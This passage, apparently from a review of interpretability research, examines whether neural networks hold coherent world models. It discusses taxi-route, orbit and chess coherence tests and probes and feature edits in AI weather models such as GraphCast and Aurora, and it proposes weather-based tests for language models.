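| Going five years without sleep | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The sentence probabilities barely distinguish these events, while the directions put them in nearly the same order as people did.

There is much less evidence that models use the directions, and Lepori and colleagues call it preliminary. They added the directions to two small models while the models completed 30 sentence openings. After "Someone measured the furniture using a", Gemma 2 2B normally continued with a tape measure or a ruler. With the "impossible" direction, it suggested a telescope or a microscope, but also a laser, which can measure furniture. With the "inconceivable" direction, Llama 3.2 3B still described an ordinary event, hitting a ball with a bat.

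On average, the unedited model assigned lower probability to the completions as the steering moved from improbable to inconceivable, as expected. But strong steering in almost any direction might make a model write unlikely text, and the test had no random direction for comparison.

None of the test sets covered weather. Lepori and colleagues suggest using the directions to test which violations of physics a model represents as impossible, and weather would suit this well. Pairs such as "the puddle froze at −10 °C" and "the puddle froze at 30 °C" differ only in a number, so a direction that separated them would have to reflect the link between temperature and ice.

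### A unit for weather forecasts

Some parts of language models seem to respond to text about weather. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of the internal units of language models, has an entry for unit 1314 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. One user labelled it "weather forecasts". Another noted that it responds especially to "chance of", and to promotional text that contains "some days we post". GPT-4 Turbo automatically labelled it as responding to weather-related words and numbers.

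The labels suggest that GPT-2 Small learned the typical wording of forecasts, but they don't show that the unit represents rain or how likely rain is. A unit that is active after "chance of" could simply make "rain" and "showers" more likely as the next word. Its place in the last layer fits that role, since no later layer can use its output. The promotional text suggests that the unit may respond to more than one kind of phrase. Neuronpedia lists no scores for how well any of the labels predict when the unit is active.

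Setting the unit to zero would show whether it matters for predicting text about weather. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with a neuron for location, and the model's predictions worsened most on passages about climate. That experiment and the edits that Bhalla and colleagues made to a stated temperature are the closest to an intervention on a weather variable in a language model. Neither changed the weather in a described scene, and the studies of Othello, cities and containers did not involve weather.

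One simple experiment is still missing. "The rain started as Maria left the house" and "The rain stopped as Maria left the house" differ by one word, and both mention rain. Researchers could add the same neutral sentences to each, train a probe on many such pairs to read whether it is still raining, and then switch that property inside the model. If the model uses the property, switching it to "raining" should change several parts of the continuation together. Maria should be more likely to open an umbrella, the pavement should be wet an hour later, and a picnic in the next paragraph should move indoors. If only the answer to "Is it raining?" changed, the edit would have altered a representation of the wording rather than the weather.

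## Do correct readouts add up to a coherent world model?

Most probes read one property at a time, and most interventions change one. A model could do well on every such test without consistently representing how the properties relate. For example, it might represent pressure and wind but not the link between them. Researchers have built coherence tests for domains with exact rules, such as street maps, planetary orbits and board games, but failures on these tests are harder to interpret than they first seemed.

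### Two tests on a street with four corners

A common way to check whether a network has learned the rules of a domain is to count how often its next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a high score on this test can prove little. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because full columns are so rare.

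Two situations can allow the same next move and differ only several moves later, so the team's tests compare longer continuations. For example, an invented street has four corners, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A taxi can move one corner east or west but cannot leave the street. It can move either way from both B and C, but "east, east" is legal from B and illegal from C.

| Test | First route from A | Second route from A | Coherent model | Incoherent model |
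|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (same corner) | east (ends at B) | east, east, west (ends at B) | allows "east, east" after both | allows it only after the first |
| Distinction (different corners) | east (ends at B) | east, east (ends at C) | allows "east, east" only after the first | allows it after both |

A model allows a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, which the team set at 1%. In the compression test, a pair of routes passes if the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test has two scores. Recall is the share of the real differences that the model gets right. Three continuations of up to four moves are legal from B but become illegal from C at the last move: "east, east", "east, west, east, east" and "west, east, east, east". A model that gets only "east, east" right has a recall of 1/3. Precision is the share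 of the model's own differences that are real.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the training data did not include the map itself. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths ("noisy" routes), and a third from random walks.

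The table shows how they did. For the last two columns, the team gave each move a 10% or 75% chance of being replaced with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next moves | Position read by a probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
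| Noisy shortest | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. When detours replaced 1% of its moves, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 69%.

The team also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route could not be drawn with real ones. Even for the random-walk network, the map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers took correct routes and changed moves at random, at the network's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

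Random walks probably helped because they include moves that a sensible driver would never make. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa gives the same explanation for Othello, where championship players avoid bad moves that random players make. Othello-GPT did well on both tests when trained on synthetic games and badly when trained on championship games.

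The study also tested language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" imply the same seating, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score among eight models was 0.53. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. This is the most relevant part of the study for weather, because the models had to work out a situation from descriptions in ordinary language.

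### The map inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which left one direction per intersection. On new rides, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

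They then tested whether the network uses these directions. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its true position and added the one for a different intersection that was also one move away. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it in 8% of cases when they used the directions of random intersections.

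A map includes both positions and the streets that connect them. To look for streets, the team added an intersection's direction to a neutral activation, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

The network also represents the compass bearing of the destination, which it uses to reach distant destinations but hardly needs for following the streets. When the team removed this information, the share of distant destinations that the taxi reached fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal.

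Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to overlap between the intersections' directions. An activation has 1,600 numbers, but 90% of the variation among 4,516 intersection directions lies in 244 dimensions. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48°, which has a cosine of 0.67, so a signal for one intersection also registers at about two-thirds strength on its nearest neighbour. The true position normally still registers most strongly, but if its signal weakens and noise increases, a wrong intersection can register more strongly. The network may then choose a move that is legal at the wrong intersection but not where the taxi is.

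Many such slips do no harm because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The network also keeps track of recent positions, which helps it recover. Serious errors occur mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination. States with at least 60 moves taken and 20 to go made up 0.1% of the states in rides like those used for training, but 5.4% of the states in the team's version of the map test. They accounted for 57% of the illegal moves in that test.

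### What a failed test can prove

A network may make an illegal move because its map is missing a street, or because its map is accurate but its estimate of the current position is wrong. The output is the same in both cases, so a behavioural failure does not necessarily mean that the network lacks a world model. It does show that some step from representation to action is unreliable.

The compression test seems especially prone to this ambiguity. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network placed both routes at the correct shared intersection in every pair, including 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from 1–4 to 61–99 moves away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score therefore depended heavily on what happened after the intersection where the network was supposed to represent the two routes as having met.

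The test is also strict. A pair passes only if the network gives a probability above 1% to every move in 30 sampled continuations of 85 moves each, or 2,550 moves in total. If each move independently had a 0.1% chance of falling below that threshold, only about 8% of pairs would pass.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already restricted its taxi tests to rides that required no more planning than those in training, so that planning failures would not be mistaken for errors in the map. It also trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next move. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a probe recovered 94.8% of street connections from a network trained this way, compared with 81.9% from a same-sized network trained only to predict moves.

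Beckmann and colleagues' reply did not find a good map in every network. In the two trained on shortest and noisy shortest routes, they could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, and their probe recovered 24% and 12% of street connections. Both networks encoded the destination's direction but little that resembled a street map. Vafa and colleagues' probe had read the taxi's position correctly more than 90% of the time in the same networks. Part of the gap may come from differences in probing and counting, since a score averaged over rides gives more weight to busy intersections. Even so, the accurate position readout did not mean that the networks had a good map.

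Overlap does not fully explain the random-walk network's failures either. When the researchers strengthened the true position's signal after every move, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. But failures under heavy detours fell only from 37% to 28%, and the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. The experiment shows that the network can use a clear position signal. However, the researchers had to supply the correct position, and the network normally has to produce that signal itself.

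### Good orbits, wrong forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa and a partly different team, tests coherence by adapting a network to new tasks and measuring its inductive bias, which is how it fills in the gaps when it has only a few examples. For example, someone who understands gravity and sees the force on a planet at ten points can work out the force at other points from the planet's distance to its star.

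In games such as Othello, the researchers gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. They trained the network further on 100 labelled move sequences, looked at its predictions for other sequences, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network extrapolates from the board, it should make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often make different predictions for sequences that lead to different boards. For planets, the labels were simple functions of masses, relative positions and velocities.

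The orbit network had learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. But its inductive bias towards the physical state was poor. The team also trained it to predict gravitational force. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. A simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

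This comparison was somewhat unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but nobody could work out that mass from the orbit alone, because it hardly affects the orbit around a much heavier star. The team partly allowed for this by including two known force values from each test system in the training data. In a separate test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that mass made no difference, and the predictions were still poor, so missing masses can't explain the whole failure.

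The Othello results raise another doubt about the measure. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored no better on the two inductive bias scores after learning Othello than an untrained one did. The trained network scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling boards apart, while the untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both networks then learned to judge which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Training on the game had produced something useful about the board that the two scores did not capture.

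The paper includes a small test of language models from 2025. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each saw the full path of a planet and the force at 10 of 450 points, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their estimates for the other points were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and no current models, so it is too limited to support strong conclusions.

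In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the question was whether AI had already made the leap from prediction to a world model, not whether it could. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated what might make the leap possible. They first blame the way the orbit network's coordinates were encoded. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. A probe on the trained network's token vectors recovered position with an R² of only 0.86, which Liu and colleagues consider too imprecise for calculating distances and forces.

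Researchers trained new networks on continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up. The result depended on how many earlier positions the network could see.

| Positions visible | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

When the network is given a long history of positions, it seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. It predicts better over many steps than a network given only two positions, even though it represents the force less precisely.

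The evidence that the second network uses Newton's law is weaker than the table suggests. It comes only from linear probes, with no intervention to test whether the network uses the force. The stars in the new data also all had the same mass, so the strength of the force depended only on distance. But the first network shows that a network can fail to learn Newton's law without learning a jumble of unrelated rules instead. An ellipse is a coherent and correct description of an orbit, though it can't be used to answer every question that a law of force can.

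### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Average scores can hide errors in situations that the test rarely includes. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) therefore search for such situations in chess. They call a network sound if it never chooses an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves. A single counterexample disproves soundness, and finding one doesn't require a probability threshold.

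The researchers trained 24 networks using different sets of games and training methods. The networks trained on the largest sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. An opponent program then played against each network from 1,000 openings. On each turn, the program picked the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

None of the networks was sound. One trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, and in 67% against an opponent that moved at random. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in only about 38% of games. That rate rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening, so much of the network's apparent reliability depended on playing games similar to those it was trained on.

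Some of the failures may have little to do with how well the networks learned the rules of chess. The training games had at most 150 moves, and many networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that length. The taxi network had similar trouble on long rides. But length alone cannot explain why the results for the human-game network changed with the type of opening.

Balogh and Jelasity also probed the networks for piece positions. An opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe was usually no better at forcing errors than one that played randomly. For the network trained on 10 million random games, about 86% of the illegal moves that the probe-confusing opponent provoked were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded, so the correct information was often available in the activations when the network made its mistake.

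They conclude that the boards their probes read have little causal connection to the moves in most of the networks. That may be too strong, because they probed only the last layer. By then, a network may already have used the board to choose its move, and a copy left over in the final activation would have no further effect. The successful edits to Othello-GPT and the taxi network all changed earlier layers. Editing earlier layers of these chess networks would be a better test.

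### Coherence tests for weather

Nobody appears to have run these tests on weather, so their weather versions are inferred. A compression test could use two descriptions of the same atmospheric state that differ in units, wording and order. One might give a temperature of 4 °C and a falling pressure of 1,002 hPa, and the other 39 °F and a falling pressure of 29.59 inches of mercury. A coherent model should give the same chance of rain for the next six hours after both.

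The taxi version compares two histories that end in the same place. This would be risky for weather, because two mornings can end with identical readings at the ground while the air above differs, and the earlier weather may hold a clue to that difference. A model would then be right to give different forecasts. A weather version must therefore compare two descriptions that contain the same information, not just the same final readings.

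For the distinction test, a researcher could change one pressure reading. Suppose a town at 50°N and a station 300 km to its west both report 1,010 hPa, with similar pressure all around, so there is little to drive a wind. If the western station instead reports 1,005 hPa, the wind above the layer slowed by friction should blow from the south at roughly 12 metres per second. At 50°S, the same change should produce a wind from the north. A model that links pressure to wind should therefore reverse the wind's direction when only the hemisphere changes.

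The test should also cover more than the next hour, because two atmospheric states may both lead to a dry hour but differ by evening, just as B and C allow the same next move. Weather has no list of legal continuations to check against, so the researcher could run a physical weather model many times from each state and compare how its probabilities change between the states with how the language model's change.

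Ran and colleagues' textbook problems come closest to this. Some were reworded and some had one condition changed, but solving them required a calculation rather than a forecast from a described state.

An adversarial test could search real weather records for conditions that make a model predict something physically impossible, such as a dew point several degrees above the air temperature. This is impossible because the dew point is the temperature to which air must cool to become saturated. If the errors appeared only in rare conditions, the taxi results would be a reason to look inside the model before concluding that it does not represent humidity. Strengthening the correct value in the activations might be enough to fix the forecast.

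Average temperatures by place cannot answer any of these questions, because Oslo's July normal is the same whether the pressure there today is 985 or 1,025 hPa. Asking about normals in different words can test whether a model's stored facts are consistent, and GPT-5's failure to reproduce the regional pattern of warming shows that a model can get the average right without getting the regional detail right. But neither test involves a changing weather state, so neither can show whether a model represents how a fall in pressure should affect the wind.

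## What do probes find in networks trained on weather data?

AI weather models, which language-model agents can call for a forecast, learn from records of the atmosphere instead of text. Researchers probing these models know the temperature, wind and pressure at every point of the input and can check whether an edited forecast still obeys the laws of physics. Such studies show how much probing can establish about weather when there is plenty of data to check against, but they cannot show what a language model represents.

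### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the world's weather six hours ahead from two snapshots, the latest and one from six hours earlier. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. An encoder condenses the snapshots onto a mesh of 40,962 points covering the globe, each with an activation of 512 numbers. In each of 16 layers, every mesh point receives information from linked points, some nearby and some far away, and adds a correction to its activation. A decoder converts the final activations into a predicted change in the weather, which GraphCast adds to the latest snapshot. To forecast ten days ahead, GraphCast runs 40 times, using each prediction as the latest snapshot for the next run.

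Aurora, from Microsoft, follows the same sequence but is a transformer with 1.3 billion weights, compared with GraphCast's 37 million. Its 48 layers use attention within small regions of the map, and it predicts the next snapshot directly instead of the change. Nobody programmed the equations of atmospheric physics into either model. Besides the weather, their inputs include the time and position, the height of the terrain, and a map of land and sea.

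### Features inside GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, ran GraphCast for one step from every six-hourly ERA5 snapshot between 1979 and 2019. They saved the activations at the eighth layer and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each one as

activation ≈ b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆

The directions w₁ to w₄₀₉₆ and the constant b are the same everywhere on Earth, but the strengths a₁ to a₄₀₉₆ vary with mesh point and time. At most 32 of the strengths can be nonzero at any given point and time. The autoencoder was trained without weather labels.

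Many of the resulting features rise and fall in daily or yearly cycles. One follows the belt of heavy rain near the equator, another is active over deserts in the early morning, and a third is active over rain forests in the daytime. MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the process on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data have them, but they mostly marked fixed regions of the globe instead of weather patterns. The researchers compared the two sets of features by eye, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the structure comes from training.

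Two features in GraphCast closely track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among the model's inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from other variables, but stress that they have shown only a correlation. The correlation is weak evidence for this because GraphCast receives the time of year and the air temperature, and almost any feature that follows the polar seasons will also track the ice. A better test would subtract the normal seasonal cycle from both the features and the ice extent, then check whether the Arctic feature is weaker in years with unusually little ice.

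### Strengthening a hurricane

To look for storms, the team used maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones, and trained a separate probe on each feature. Only about one mesh point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so a probe that always answered "no" would be 99.99% accurate. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of cyclones detected):

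F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best feature scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. For atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air), single neurons did much better, at 0.30. No feature scored above 0.1 for blocking, in which a nearly stationary area of high pressure diverts the weather for days. GraphCast's input covers only six hours, which may be too short to show that a high is stationary.

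MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the cyclone feature might detect only strong rotation in the air. They ran ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida from 28 August 2021, multiplying the feature by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step. Larger values lowered the storm's central pressure and strengthened its winds, while smaller values weakened the storm. At 1.5 the storm grew without limit, but at the other values it roughly followed Ida's path and died out over land.

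The researchers then checked whether the edited storms were physically possible. In a hurricane, the inward force from pressure differences roughly balances the outward forces from the air's curved path and the Earth's rotation:

g × slope = v²/r + f × v

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, the slope is that of a surface of equal pressure, v is the wind speed, r is the distance from the eye, and f depends on latitude. At 28°N, f is about 0.000068 per second. At 50 km from the eye, the right-hand side is 0.0347 m/s² for a wind of 40 m/s and 0.0534 m/s² for a wind of 50 m/s. A 25% stronger wind therefore needs a 54% steeper slope.

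For moderate edits, the wind speeds calculated from the predicted pressure closely matched the predicted winds. The predictions also approximately obeyed two more general laws, the conservation of mass and the relation between pressure, temperature and height. So a single edit changed several variables in the right proportions, which nobody has shown for weather in a language model. The feature may encode the relation between wind and pressure, or later layers may restore the balance between them after almost any edit. MacMillan and Ouellette do not rule out the second explanation.

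### Do the storm features do what their labels suggest?

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used the same autoencoder to study seven storms that strengthened rapidly. They chose one feature associated with convection, the rising of warm, moist air, and one associated with rotation near the surface. Resetting each feature to its normal level on days without a storm reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa for convection and 3.0 hPa for rotation. Resetting other features that were active about equally often worldwide changed the predicted fall by less than 0.1 hPa.

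That control is weaker than it looks. Inside the storms, the other features were only about 2% as strong as the convection features, so resetting them changed very little. Random edits of the same size would be a stronger comparison, but Gu and Last ran those only for a group of convection features.

GraphCast tends to underestimate the strength of such storms, so they also tried amplifying the features. With the best setting for each storm, amplifying the convection feature reduced the pressure error by 2% to 75%, with a median of 51%. But choosing that setting requires knowing how the storm turned out. The table shows the errors when they chose each storm's setting using the other six storms. The last row shows the errors for a simple statistical correction, which adds GraphCast's average error on the other six storms to its forecast.

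| Method | Median error in central pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|
| Unedited GraphCast | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 |
| Rotation feature amplified | 2.5 |
| Statistical correction | 2.3 |

Editing the rotation feature changes the forecast, but works no better than a correction that ignores the network's activations. The edit has the advantage of changing the whole storm and not just the reported pressure. The errors are also measured against ERA5, in which these storms are more than 40 hPa too weak. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Guiding the Forecast* by comparing edited Aurora forecasts with storm observations, and they report significantly smaller errors in wind speed.

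Gu and Last also found a feature that matters to the forecast but has no obvious meteorological meaning. When they rotated all the weather around the globe, the feature stayed at the same mesh points instead of moving with the weather. Setting it to zero raised the error by 19% in a two-day forecast of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which is about 5.5 km up. Removing a different feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference.

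A probe for rain or wind would miss this feature, yet the forecast depends on it. Gu and Last suggest that such features might help carry information between regions, but their first test of this idea found almost no effect. Alternatively, if the feature is nearly constant at its mesh points, later layers may rely on that constant, and setting it to zero would give them inputs unlike any in training. Replacing the feature with its average value would test this explanation.

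### What Aurora already receives

The Aurora studies show why a probe needs a baseline that uses the network's raw inputs. In *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora’s Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2026), a linear probe on the encoder's output distinguished land from sea with 99.87% accuracy. The test area, which included East Asia and Australia, was not in the probe's training data, and most errors were on coastlines. But Aurora's inputs include a map of land and sea, so a baseline could read the answer from that map. The result shows that the encoder preserves the map, but it isn't evidence that the encoder infers where the land is.

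The same applies to the concepts in a companion study, *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2025). The last column of the table shows what Aurora receives.

| Property | Accuracy | Recall | Relevant input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or sea | 99.9% | 99.8% | map of land and sea |
| Heat above the 75th percentile | 95.7% | 95.1% | surface air temperature |
| Heat above the 99th percentile | 99.0% | 79.5% | surface air temperature |
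| Instability, K-index threshold 20 | 98.8% | 98.2% | temperature and humidity by height |
| Instability, K-index threshold 35 | 99.3% | 92.1% | temperature and humidity by height |

The K-index estimates how likely thunderstorms are from temperatures (T) and dew points (D) at three pressure levels, in hPa:

K = (T₈₅₀ − T₅₀₀) + D₈₅₀ − (T₇₀₀ − D₇₀₀)

For example, temperatures of 18, 6 and −8 °C at 850, 700 and 500 hPa, with dew points of 14 and 2 °C at the lower two levels, give a K index of 26 + 14 − 4 = 36. The index only adds and subtracts these five numbers, so a linear probe that received them directly would be almost perfect. Aurora receives humidity instead of dew points, but a short formula converts one to the other. A baseline for extreme heat would need only the temperature and the local threshold. Richards and Balan report no baseline trained on the raw inputs, but one would probably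 match or beat their probes.

They interpret the lower recall for the rarest heat as a limitation of Aurora, but it could just as well be a limitation of the probe. Judging from the published scores, only about 3% of the examples exceeded the 99th percentile, so a probe that always answered "no" would be about 97% accurate. With so few positive examples, an ordinary probe will tend to miss some of them even if the activations contain the temperature exactly. All the data in the companion study came from two and a half days in July 2024, which is too short a period to show how Aurora represents rare events in general.

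A more informative target would be one that is not given directly in the inputs. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, probed a Korean rainfall model for the cause of the rain, such as a front, convection or air forced up by mountains. Their labels came from meteorologists' reports, while the model mainly received radar images. They conclude that the model represents these causes. But the model also received the date and location, which can be strong predictors of the cause of rain in Korea, so the obvious baseline is a probe trained only on the date and location.

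Season is also easy to find but hard to interpret. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026), the main direction of variation in a small version of Aurora separated winter from summer over the United States and accounted for 24% of the variance. Stormy and calm days overlapped, but the study included only 17 stormy days. Since weather varies strongly with the season, the same analysis of the raw maps might well find the same direction.

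### Do linear methods miss thresholds?

Some weather patterns matter only once they pass a threshold. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) argues that ordinary sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to such patterns because they process every feature with the same function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Cheon replaced this function with a flexible curve for each feature, an idea from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), and compared the two versions on SONNY, a small AI weather model.

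The new version of the autoencoder had a feature that was strongest over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. The ordinary version's closest match was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Both versions located Typhoon Mangkhut to within 3 degrees. The new version used 95% of its 1,024 features and the ordinary one used 55%, but the criterion for counting a feature as used differed between them. The new version's reconstructions explained 84.2% of the variance in the activations, slightly less than the ordinary version's 86.6%.

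The heatwave result does not show that linear methods miss thresholds. The ordinary function has a threshold, since it stays at zero until its input is large enough, but it cannot rise more and more steeply above that point. The ordinary autoencoder also trained badly, leaving nearly half of its features unused, which may be why it missed the heatwave. MacMillan and Ouellette added a term to their training to revive unused features, and an autoencoder trained with that term would make a fairer comparison.

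Cheon then added the heatwave feature's direction to SONNY's activations. At the highest setting, the 24-hour forecast for Europe became 1.42 °C warmer on average, and more than 3 °C warmer in parts of France and Spain. Pressure also changed as expected in a heatwave. This is evidence that the direction affects the forecast. But the edit adds a fixed direction, as it would with an ordinary autoencoder, so the result isn't evidence that the new curves were needed to find that direction.

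### Reading a forecast halfway through

Beylich and colleagues took a different approach, adapted from work on language models. They decoded the activations after every layer of GraphCast, Aurora and a smaller model, ArchesWeather, to see how the forecast develops. A decoder expects activations from the last layer, so they first trained a translator for each earlier layer:

translated activation = W × activation + b

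Training chose W and b to make the result as close as possible to the activation at the last layer.

GraphCast's forecast improved with nearly every layer. Even with all the layers between the encoder and the decoder skipped, its mean squared error for most variables was only 30% to 70% of that of a persistence forecast, which assumes the weather won't change. The change this shortened model predicted in the height of the 500 hPa surface had a correlation of 0.82 with the change the full model predicted.

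Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder do a substantial part of the forecasting. The encoder has access to both snapshots, so it could estimate which way the weather is moving. However, the translator may have done some of the forecasting itself, as a flexible probe can learn a task by itself, because it learned to predict the result of all 16 layers from the encoder's output. The forecasts were clearly worse without translators.

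In all three models, early layers changed broad patterns and later layers added detail. This too could partly come from the translators, which minimise squared error and so favour smooth predictions when the details are uncertain. But Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, also found this progression in GraphCast and Aurora, and in GraphCast they measured it in the activations without decoding them.

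The decoded forecasts also passed a physical test, which checked whether the forces from pressure differences and from the Earth's rotation balanced. At scales above about 1,000 km, this balance held from the earliest layers in GraphCast and Aurora. At smaller scales, it improved as the forecast developed. But the decoder has learned to produce realistic weather maps, so some of the balance may come from it rather than from the activations.

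### One description of the atmosphere, or several?

If different networks learn the same internal description of the atmosphere, that description probably reflects the atmosphere more than the design of any one network. Craig and colleagues checked whether two models treat the same pairs of weather states as similar. They took each model's activations at one location at many times, found the ten nearest neighbours of each, and measured how well the two models agreed on them. In preliminary results for January 2020, different versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95 with each other. Scores between GraphCast and Aurora ranged from about 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes to about 0.8 in the tropics. For comparison, earlier work found scores of 0.06 to 0.22 between language models and image models.

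This similarity was measured between two quite different designs, GraphCast and Aurora. But both models receive much the same weather maps, and two networks that merely preserved their inputs would also represent the same states as similar. The similarity would show that the models learned something in common only if it were higher than expected from the maps alone.

Craig and colleagues also conjecture about what the shared description might be. They picture each mesh point's activation as a particle in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Each layer moves every particle by an amount that depends on the others. They hypothesise that the particles move towards the minimum of a learned quantity similar to free energy in physics, with large steps first and smaller ones later. If so, the forecast would come from physical laws different from those in conventional weather models.

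The progression from broad patterns to detail fits this hypothesis, but it also has a simpler explanation. Most of the variation in the atmosphere is at large scales, so a network can reduce its error fastest by getting the large scales right first, as Beylich and colleagues note. Craig and colleagues say that one step of their argument is not rigorous and that their conclusions are tentative. A stronger test would estimate the supposed free energy from some forecasts and check whether the activations move toward lower free energy in others.

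### Accurate forecasts with doubtful physics

Tests of the forecasts themselves give mixed results. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes a test of whether variables stay consistent with each other in four models, including GraphCast and Aurora. Partway through a 60-day forecast, researchers gave each model perfect values for one variable, such as temperature, and checked whether its errors in the others shrank too. The models responded very differently. The two general-purpose models spread the correction sensibly to other variables, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed this mostly fails.

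Real weather also has a "butterfly effect", in which tiny differences grow quickly and eventually change the weather everywhere. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models failed to reproduce the rapid early growth. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) traces this failure to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Training on data with more of those motions made the models behave more like physical ones, but also made their forecasts less accurate. Models in the same study also learned to predict past weather from present weather, which appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics. So a network can forecast well, and keep wind and pressure in balance, without reproducing how the atmosphere evolves.

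### What weather data make possible

ERA5 gives researchers the state of the atmosphere at every hour, so they can probe for changing conditions instead of long-term averages. Probes of language models have mostly used place names, which contain no information about a particular day's weather. The forecast discussions that Higgins and colleagues paired with weather charts could help researchers probe language models for changing conditions too. A researcher could run a language model on a discussion that mentions a cold front but gives no wind direction, then train a probe on the model's activations to predict the wind direction shown on the chart. The baseline would be a simple model that predicts the wind direction from the words of the discussion.

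The training objective also affects what a network represents. A weather network has to predict every variable everywhere, so keeping track of wind helps it even if the researcher only cares about temperature. A language model that only has to predict whether someone will need an umbrella can discard information about wind.

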